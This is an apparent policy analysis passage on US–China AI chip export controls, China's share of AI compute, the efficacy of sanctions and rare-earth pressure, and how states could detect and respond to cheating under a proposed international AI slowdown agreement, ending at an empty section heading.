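Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims control over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, but it still needs its allies to cooperate. Some members of Congress evidently think the Netherlands and Japan sell too much to Chinese chipmakers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes bills that would compel both countries to match American limits on those sales.

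### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded by selling China modified versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

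The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced that system, but in the spring it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It allowed them again in the summer in return for 15% of the revenue, as Crouse (2025) describes in *Huang 'Disappointed' as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips*. By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. On its third-quarter earnings call, Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

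In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms the next month. Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, the buyer had to screen anyone using them remotely, and sales of each product to China could not exceed half of its sales to American customers. The United States also collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

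The H200 trade lasted less than a year. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

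On 16 November the bureau extended its controls from chips to rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is American-owned.

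The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports. Nvidia replied that it would lose nothing because it had enough other buyers. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

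### How much compute does China have?

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones |
| AI Futures Project, for Plan A | 8% | China's share before the deal |
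| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 10% | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones |
| Tao, November 2025 | Roughly 15% | An older Epoch AI estimate |

The April figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the October figure from its *Geopolitics of AI*, and the oldest from Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*. Smuggling could explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. At 5%, Chinese companies would own about 1 million. Adding the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in raises China's share to about 8%.

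The smuggling estimate is uncertain, but other evidence supports it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Its estimate of the number of smuggled chips was somewhat lower than Epoch AI's, though each falls within the other's range of uncertainty. China also recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, a gap that may also reflect smuggling.

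China can add to its own compute by renting chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, projects that chips abroad will supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The institute made this projection before anyone could see the effect of the November rule.

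China's own factories so far add little to its supply of AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Among the largest single sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

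The Chinese government has added to China's chip shortage by keeping out the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, whose sale the US had approved. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so these chips represent more than half as much computing power as Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

### What does denial achieve?

Chinese models lag by much less than you would expect from the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States had 72% of the world's AI compute, about seven times China's share, yet the MIRI researchers put the nearest Chinese company only six months behind. In May Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) said that American models led by "at least several months". President Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year and possibly two, according to CBS News.

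Anthropic attributes the small gap to talented Chinese researchers, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. If this is right, chip controls slow Chinese companies but can't stop them from copying. Anthropic competes with those companies and would benefit from tighter controls, though it quotes Chinese executives who say the shortage of chips is their main constraint.

How much time a cut in compute would gain depends on how fast the rival replaces what it lost. If a government removes a share s of the rival's compute, and that compute normally doubles every d months, the rival needs

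T = d × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

to get back to where it was. Suppose the November rule eliminated all rented compute, and that this was a quarter of China's total. The setback would be five months if Chinese compute doubles every year, and two and a half months if it doubles every six months, the rate in Gan's model. China could shorten the delay by buying more Huawei chips or admitting the H200s. To gain years, a government would have to keep the rival's compute growing more slowly for years, which is what the limits on lithography and memory are for.

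Denying a rival technology in this way mostly helps a slowdown by giving the leading state room to slow down. In the earlier formula for a unilateral slowdown, the time gained is proportional to the lead. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and measures against distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, two to four times the six months used in that formula. But the leading state could equally use that lead to stay ahead.

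### Do sanctions change a government's mind?

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues. Its third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes since the First World War. The researchers scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By that standard, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time. The rate was about half for modest demands, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30% for major changes of policy.

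In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes among the 115 in the previous edition. He accepted a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demand and nothing else explained the concession better. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the 40, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and that three were unclear. That left five successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

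Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that sanctions often work alongside military pressure, so a study should credit them with a share of the result. Pape's figure is the relevant one for a government that wants to know whether sanctions could replace force. A government planning to combine several kinds of pressure can hope for a higher success rate.

Both studies may also miss many successes. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target that expects to give in will usually do so when threatened, before sanctions are imposed. The sanctions governments impose are therefore mostly the ones that targets have decided to endure. A new threat against China or the United States might therefore be more likely to succeed than the published rates suggest. Controls in place since 2022 are probably less likely to succeed than those rates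 suggest, because China has already shown that it can withstand them.

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) also argues that states concede less when they expect further conflict with the state sanctioning them, because it could use the concession against them later. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power would be especially afraid of conceding.

In the payoff game, the more a government is asked to give up, the heavier the sanctions have to be. Mutual restraint is worth 3 per period to each state, so a government that expects 3.5 from racing would give in to sanctions that lower its payoff by more than 0.5 per period. If it expects 5.5, they have to lower it by more than 2.5.

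The government imposing the sanctions has its own limit. Restraint is worth 2 per period more to it than an open race. If sanctions work with probability p, and otherwise stay in place and cost it c per period, they are worth imposing only if

c < 2p / (1 − p)

The value of c must be below 1 at Hufbauer's overall success rate of about one-third, and below about 0.09 at Pape's. A historical average is only a rough guide to any single case, but at Pape's rate, sanctions would be justified only if they were unusually cheap or the rival were unusually vulnerable.

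Great powers are rarely vulnerable enough for economic pressure to make them give in. Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia kept fighting. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to make it retreat from its conquests in Asia. The embargo was highly effective at denying Japan fuel and threatened to disable its navy, but Japan's leaders chose to attack before the fuel ran out. A state that is losing access to chips might also decide to act while it still can.

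### China's rare-earth controls

China can apply pressure too, by limiting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, missile guidance and some chipmaking. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

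In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals. Supplies to American factories fell sharply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that the United States had to resume Nvidia's chip sales to China to restart the shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

The dispute escalated that autumn. On 29 September Washington expanded its trade blacklist to cover companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October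 rules for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the blacklist expansion until 9 November 2026. The April licence requirements stayed in place, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

The threat also seems to have led Washington to enforce its chip controls less strictly. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. When critics asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict it, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat.

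China has deliberately maintained its threat to restrict mineral exports. In November 2026 it extended the pause on its rare-earth controls, but only until 10 January. After the new American rule on rented computing, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Eight days later, China nevertheless extended until 27 January its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing had introduced that ban in December 2024, and most observers saw it as retaliation for that month's chip controls.

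China used rare earths to win real but small concessions from the United States, which postponed a blacklist and sold it some older chips. Beijing would be asking for much more if it used the same pressure to make Washington accept a slowdown, and the United States could retaliate, as it threatened to in 2025. The pressure will also weaken as American buyers build stockpiles and find other suppliers. But rare earths could be quite effective against an American attempt to force China into an agreement, because Beijing would only have to make the sanctions expensive enough for Washington to give up.

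### Do chip controls create bargaining power or use it up?

Supporters of chip export controls think a larger American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. Anthropic argues that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. AI Frontiers argues that if either country refused or later revoked inspections, the other could still slow that country's AI work by restricting the fragile chip supply chain.

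Opponents reply that each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, and that an industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers can ignore the restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued this for years, though he had an obvious interest in selling to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, some US officials came to agree and approved H200 exports to China partly to slow its push for independence from foreign chips.

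China's AI chip industry is growing. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum expects China to stop depending on foreign AI processors by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI, by contrast, expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

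Epoch AI's view looks better supported, because Epoch measures computing capacity, while Futurum cites Huawei's rapidly rising revenue. Revenue can rise without a matching increase in compute when prices go up. Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by 20 to 50% over two months in 2026, partly because memory was scarce, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

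It is less clear that the controls caused the drive for self-reliance. China launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the 2022 controls. The Institute for Progress predicted that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever Washington allowed, and China's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports that prediction. Still, Beijing might have welcomed foreign chips if Washington had never cut them off. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing within a few years, and Huawei gained customers that might otherwise never have tried its chips.

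A later agreement would depend on whether China still wanted American chips. The United States could offer them in return for inspections until at least 2030 if Epoch AI is right. If Futurum is right, the offer would lose most of its value by 2028, and inspectors would also have to rely more on SMIC's and Huawei's records to count China's chips. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 suggests that it would already concede little for older chips, so Washington might have to offer its best ones.

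China would also have to believe that the United States would lift the controls in return for a slowdown. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", a goal that China can't satisfy by slowing its own AI programme. To use the controls to help bring about a slowdown, Washington would have to name the steps that would end them and persuade Congress to agree.

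Renting China compute in third countries would be a safer reward for joining a slowdown than exporting chips to it, provided inspectors could see what the tenants were doing with the compute. If the agreement failed, the United States couldn't take back chips that Nvidia had already delivered, but a data centre in a third country could cut off a Chinese tenant within hours. Washington restricted such rentals in November to close a loophole, but it could license them again as part of a deal.

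## What can a government do if the rival agrees and then cheats?

Inspectors can find a breach without any government responding to it. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, complained that the debate over a nuclear test ban focused on detecting violations and neglected what would happen afterwards. He argued that even excellent inspections won't deter a state that thinks it can discourage, get around or withstand the response.

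A cheating state will usually dispute the evidence. Iklé thought that proof had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, describes American evidence that failed this test. The Reagan administration couldn't convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and apparently never persuaded critics that the factory had been involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the cheat, especially if the breach doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, showed little interest in North Korea's violations.

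The accuser may also hold back. If it publishes an intercepted message, the cheat learns what to hide next time. Its leaders may also have other priorities. Iklé expected an injured government to leave a past breach unpunished if punishing it would endanger long-term policies that seemed more promising. Britain and the United States, for example, kept quiet about Soviet germ weapons to protect Gorbachev. A president who wanted a trade deal could easily keep quiet about a hidden data centre.

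### Restoring the balance or punishing the cheat

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé considered four consequences that a cheating government might fear: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to Roberts, Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly, and he expected sanctions to influence cautious governments more than adventurous ones.

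Iklé also doubted that restoring the balance would deter anyone, because a cheat gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up where it would have been anyway. In the payoff game from earlier, a state that gets 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from an open race does have something to lose. But suppose a state signed only to escape sanctions and gets just 1 from the agreement, the same as from an open race. If it cheats, it gets 4 if nobody notices in time and 1 if the others notice and start racing, so cheating can't leave it worse off. If it has a 50% chance of escaping discovery, the others would have to reduce its payoff after discovery to −2 to make cheating unprofitable. A coalition that forces a rival into a slowdown should therefore keep its sanctions ready, because a threat to restart development won't deter that rival.

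Iklé wanted governments to show in advance that they would punish cheating, though he acknowledged that this would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

### From discovery to response

Before choosing a penalty, a government has to establish how many chips the site holds, how long they have been running and what they have been used for.

The government also has to work out whether a company or the rival state was responsible, since central governments don't always know what happens on their own territory. In the mid-2010s some Chinese local governments under-reported air pollution to protect their industries, and a province could shield a favoured AI company in the same way. In the United States, an undeclared cluster might belong to an intelligence agency that had told almost nobody about it. The MIRI draft forbids a state to permit excessive training runs by anyone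 in its jurisdiction, so such a run would be a breach whoever carried it out. If a company did, though, the state would be enforcing the agreement by shutting the company down, and would take part in the breach if it protected the company instead.

The accuser then demands a correction. The demand should name the site, set a deadline and describe the evidence that would settle the matter. The deadline makes a failure to answer informative, as Japan's refusal to answer questions about its battleships was in 1938.

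If the reply is unsatisfactory, the government's options include doing nothing, accommodating the violation, renegotiating, applying pressure, imposing sanctions and breaking a different arms control commitment in return, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that has studied responses to arms control violations. With AI, breaking a different commitment could be unwise, because the obvious target would be the US–China incident channel, which both countries would need most during a dispute.

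The table lists responses short of sabotage and force, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the cheat loses | What the response costs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | The secrecy of the site | Goodwill, if the suspicion is wrong |
| Publication | Reputation and foreign support | Intelligence sources; the cheat may find it harder to back down |
| Withdrawal of benefits | Imported chips, rented compute or shared data | Sales, and information about the cheat |
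| Sanctions | Trade and finance | Trade, and possible retaliation |
| Matched resumption of development | Some or all of the lead it gained | Some of the danger that the agreement reduced |
| Suspension | The others' restraint, until it complies again | Most of that danger |
| Exit | The agreement | All of that danger, with no easy way back |

Challenge inspections can slow a covert project even if they never find it. A project that has to stay small and ready to move at a day's notice will probably progress more slowly than one that can settle in a large data centre. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) takes into account how inspections affect the value of cheating as well as the chance of detecting it.

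Every penalty also needs a condition for lifting it, because otherwise the cheating state has no reason to stop. When the United States withheld data it owed Russia under New START, it offered to resume sharing if Russia complied with the treaty again, but Russia refused.

### Deadlines and vetoes in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain its conduct. Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they think even five may be too long for AI. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can have technical staff collect documents, hold closed meetings of experts, or order a challenge inspection.

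The accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", up to and including military strikes.

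The council's weakness is that it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it within 12 hours, but no member state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The United States and China matter most and might refuse to sign anything without a veto, but if they had one, the council could discipline only the other members.

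Enforcement against those two countries would fall to individual states. Article XII lets any party take protective actions if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries also have vetoes. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop its actions. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove a motive. But the same presumption would apply to a careless company and a government preparing a breakout.

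The draft's protections for whistleblowers may also conflict with its rules on sharing information. It promises to protect their identities, and the states offer them asylum, but the technical staff must pass everything they receive to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese cluster might reasonably worry that Beijing would learn their name.

Some of the draft's powers could contain a problem while the parties argue. If the technical staff can't verify what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch the chips off. The staff's director-general can also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, unless the council objects. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, send its large clusters abroad or permanently disable them. A state leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues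 acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Plan A is less formal. In the online discussion *AI 2040: is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan writes that countries would have to "muddle through" and handle problems case by case. Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust evidence standards and dispute bodies. That is true, and it also applies to the MIRI draft, which has a dispute body. The draft's deadlines are probably more useful than its council, because they define for both sides when an answer is late.

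### Should the parties manage breaches or punish them?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually intend to keep their treaties. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous text, a government's inability to carry out the treaty, or the time needed to make the required changes. They thought penalties do little about these causes, and recommended that the parties instead share information, settle disputes over meaning and help governments that are struggling.

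George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks high because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires a large change in what states do. Deeper agreements usually create larger gains from cheating, so they need larger penalties.

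A slowdown would produce many breaches of the kind the Chayeses described. The MIRI draft treats chips in separate buildings as one cluster if a fast enough connection links them, and it bans research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Honest engineers and lawyers would disagree about how to apply both rules. Governments would also have only 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the size limit, and some would probably fail. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, wants richer members to give poorer ones technical help and share the costs.

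But a slowdown would also be one of the deepest agreements states could make, because it asks governments to give up something they may believe will decide the balance of power. It would be reckless to assume nobody will cheat on purpose. The Downs argument is stronger for a secret state programme, and the Chayes argument for a late declaration or a disputed definition. But a state that cheats on purpose will say it was late to declare its programme or reads the definition differently. The parties could respond to a first apparent violation by offering help, with a deadline and extra inspections as conditions. An honest government loses little by accepting these conditions, while one with more to hide may lose a lot.

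### How much should a state forgive?

Inspectors and intelligence services will sometimes be wrong. Suppose each of two honest states has a 2% chance every month of wrongly accusing the other of cheating. If any accusation ends the agreement for good, the chance that it ends in a given month is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. An agreement that neither state violated would then last about two years on average.

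A milder rule is tit for tat, under which each state restrains its programme at first and then copies whatever the other did in the previous period. This also works badly when signals are noisy. If A wrongly thinks B has cheated, A races for a period, B answers by racing in the next, A answers that, and so on. A second error can leave both racing at once. In the long run the two states spend equal time in all four boxes of the payoff table, and each averages

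(3 + 0 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2

instead of 3. Better inspections delay the decline, but any error rate above zero eventually leads to the same average.

Per Molander studied a more forgiving rule in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985), in which a state randomly overlooks some share of apparent breaches. If both states overlook one in three, a false alarm leads to an average of two acts of retaliation before the quarrel ends.

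A rival can exploit a state that forgives too often. If the state overlooks a share g of breaches, a rival that always cheats gets 4 when a breach is overlooked and 1 when the state responds. The rival then averages 1 + 3g, which is more than the 3 it would get from complying if g is above two-thirds. This limit assumes that the state notices every breach. If it notices only half, it can overlook at most a third of the ones it notices. If the rival gets 10 instead of 4 from an overlooked breach, the state must respond to at least 78% of all breaches, so it can forgive few of them unless its inspections are nearly perfect.

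The calculation also holds only if no single breach is decisive. If the rival could win the race with one undetected breach, a state can't rely on responding to the next one.

A state can exploit a published tolerance more easily than a policy of forgiving breaches at random. If inspectors ignored any undeclared cluster below 1% of a country's compute, a cheating state could build several just under the limit. A covert project with 0.5% of the world's compute, the AI Futures Project's estimate for China, would need about 6% of China's compute, which would fit into seven such clusters. Inspectors should therefore add small breaches together.

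Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested another remedy in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). Under a "contrite" rule, a state that breaks the agreement by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back. The rule would suit a government that finds a company has hidden chips from it. After a false reading, the accuser has to be forgiving instead, because the accused state has done nothing to be contrite about.

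### An undeclared cluster

If a country declared 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors found another 20,000 in an undeclared data centre, the hidden chips would equal 1% of the declared total. At half their top speed, they would perform about 10^19 operations a second. They could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, before the state had to acknowledge the complaint. By the end of the five days allowed for an explanation, they could perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 used. The parties should therefore ask for the chips to be switched off before they argue about who owns them.

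Under Plan A, the discovery would be less urgent, because much larger projects would be running in the open, but it would still be worrying. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of its interview with Kokotajlo, about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. A single cluster of this size would equal all the compute the country should have outside those data centres.

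At 2025 prices the chips would cost around $600 million, which is too much for a few rogue engineers but not for a large company, a province or a ministry. The size of the site slightly favours an innocent explanation, because a careful covert project would probably split up its chips to avoid detection, even though that would make large training runs harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite hard to find.

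| Step | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Logs show a cloud company running existing models for customers | Someone has wiped the logs, and the network was set up for training |
| Decide who did it | The company bought smuggled chips and feared prosecution | Staff and money came from a ministry |
| Demand correction | The government switches off the chips and hands over the sales records | The government denies everything, then blames a company |
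| Choose a response | Move the chips to a declared site and inspect the company's other sites | Publish the evidence, withhold chips and rented compute, and prepare a matched resumption |
| Set terms for return | Two accurate chip registers in a row, which takes about six months | Surrender of the chips, interviews with the staff, and inspections at sites the accuser chooses |

If the rival hid the cluster in order to cheat, it has probably hidden others. Inspectors who find only one in four hidden sites should expect roughly three undiscovered sites for each one they find.

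The difficulty is that a hostile government can imitate an innocent one. It could apologise, surrender the cluster and put a few managers on trial, at a cost of 1% of its compute. Suppose the accuser initially puts the chance of a state project at 20%. If 80% of innocent governments would cooperate fully at the site, and so would 70% of hostile ones, then cooperation lowers the estimate only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

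A government would provide much better evidence by opening several other sites without warning, because a state hiding more clusters would find that hard to do.

The more an accuser would lose if the rival were cheating, the less confident it needs to be before suspending the agreement. In the payoff game, suspending when the rival is innocent lowers the accuser's payoff from 3 to 1, a loss of 2. Continuing to show restraint when the rival is cheating gives the accuser 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. The accuser should then suspend only if it is more than two-thirds sure of cheating. But if falling victim to a breakout is worth −10, as in the earlier stag hunt, showing restraint towards a cheat means a loss of 11, and the accuser should suspend if it is more than about 15% sure. Two governments could therefore agree that there is an 18% chance of a secret state programme and still disagree about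 whether to suspend. Switching off the suspect chips requires much less confidence, because it does very little harm to an innocent country.

### Why restarting is the easiest threat to believe

A government's threat to resume AI development is easy to believe, unless it fears a race more than falling behind. It doesn't need an ally or a council vote to resume, and some of its companies will want to anyway. Sanctions would cost the government money for as long as they lasted, but if the rival is racing openly, the government does better by racing too (a payoff of 1) than by holding back (a payoff of 0).

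The penalty also harms everyone it is meant to protect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that states with their own hardware may stop complying and join the race if they doubt that anyone can stop a violator. That race would be faster than one before the deal because of the compute overhang, so the penalty could be far more dangerous than a violation such as a 20,000-chip cluster.

Matching the breach would be safer than abandoning the limits, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as a match. If China ran a cluster of 20,000 chips, about 1% of its compute, the United States could restore the earlier difference in chip numbers by running 20,000 of its own. If it 
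instead used 1% of its own compute, it would run about 140,000 chips, because it has about seven times as much compute as China. Beijing could then call that a new breach and match it. The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, which required notice and consultation, is a useful precedent.

A government that resumed development could also keep the inspections going. Each side could then see how far the other had gone, which would make it easier for both to stop together. The government would be sensible to begin with steps it could reverse, such as running existing models on more chips, and to leave research into new algorithms until last, because nobody can undo it.

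## Can the penalty for cheating be built into the agreement?

A government that punishes a cheat will probably hurt itself too, so the cheat may bet that it won't act. Negotiators can make that bet less attractive by writing a penalty into the agreement that takes effect unless somebody stops it, even if the government hesitates. They can also have each side give the other control over something valuable, as medieval rulers did when they exchanged relatives as hostages.

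The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had an automatic penalty called snapback, which restored sanctions unless a vote stopped it. Plan A relies instead on mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), under which each party could disable the other's data centres if the deal broke down.

### How snapback got round the veto

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but they expected Russia or China to veto any new ones. Diplomats solved this in Security Council Resolution 2231 by changing what the Council would vote on.

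Any state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", according to the text quoted by The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on the Council's rules. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and if the draft failed, the old sanctions would return. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this.

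A complaining state was supposed to use the deal's own dispute procedure first, which could take 35 days, so the sanctions could return 65 days after a complaint. Russia and China voted for these terms in July 2015, when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

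### From the American exit to the European trigger

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Snapback gave Iran no protection against this. Iran's only recourse was to stop complying too, and from 2019 it gradually exceeded the deal's limits.

In August 2020 Washington tried to trigger snapback itself. It argued that leaving the deal had not affected its rights, because Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant (circulated by the United Nations, 2020). A month later it announced that the sanctions had returned (United Nations, *Letter dated 21 September 2020*, 2020). Almost nobody else on the Council agreed. That December the remaining parties, including Britain, France and Germany, stated that the resolution was still "fully in force", according to a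 UN report on the website Iran Watch. The Biden administration dropped the American claim in early 2021.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, about six years after Iran began breaking the deal's limits. By that summer Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The Europeans also had to act before 18 October, when Resolution 2231 would expire and snapback with it.

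On 19 September the draft to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Western governments hold that the UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

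### Sanctions that some states don't recognise

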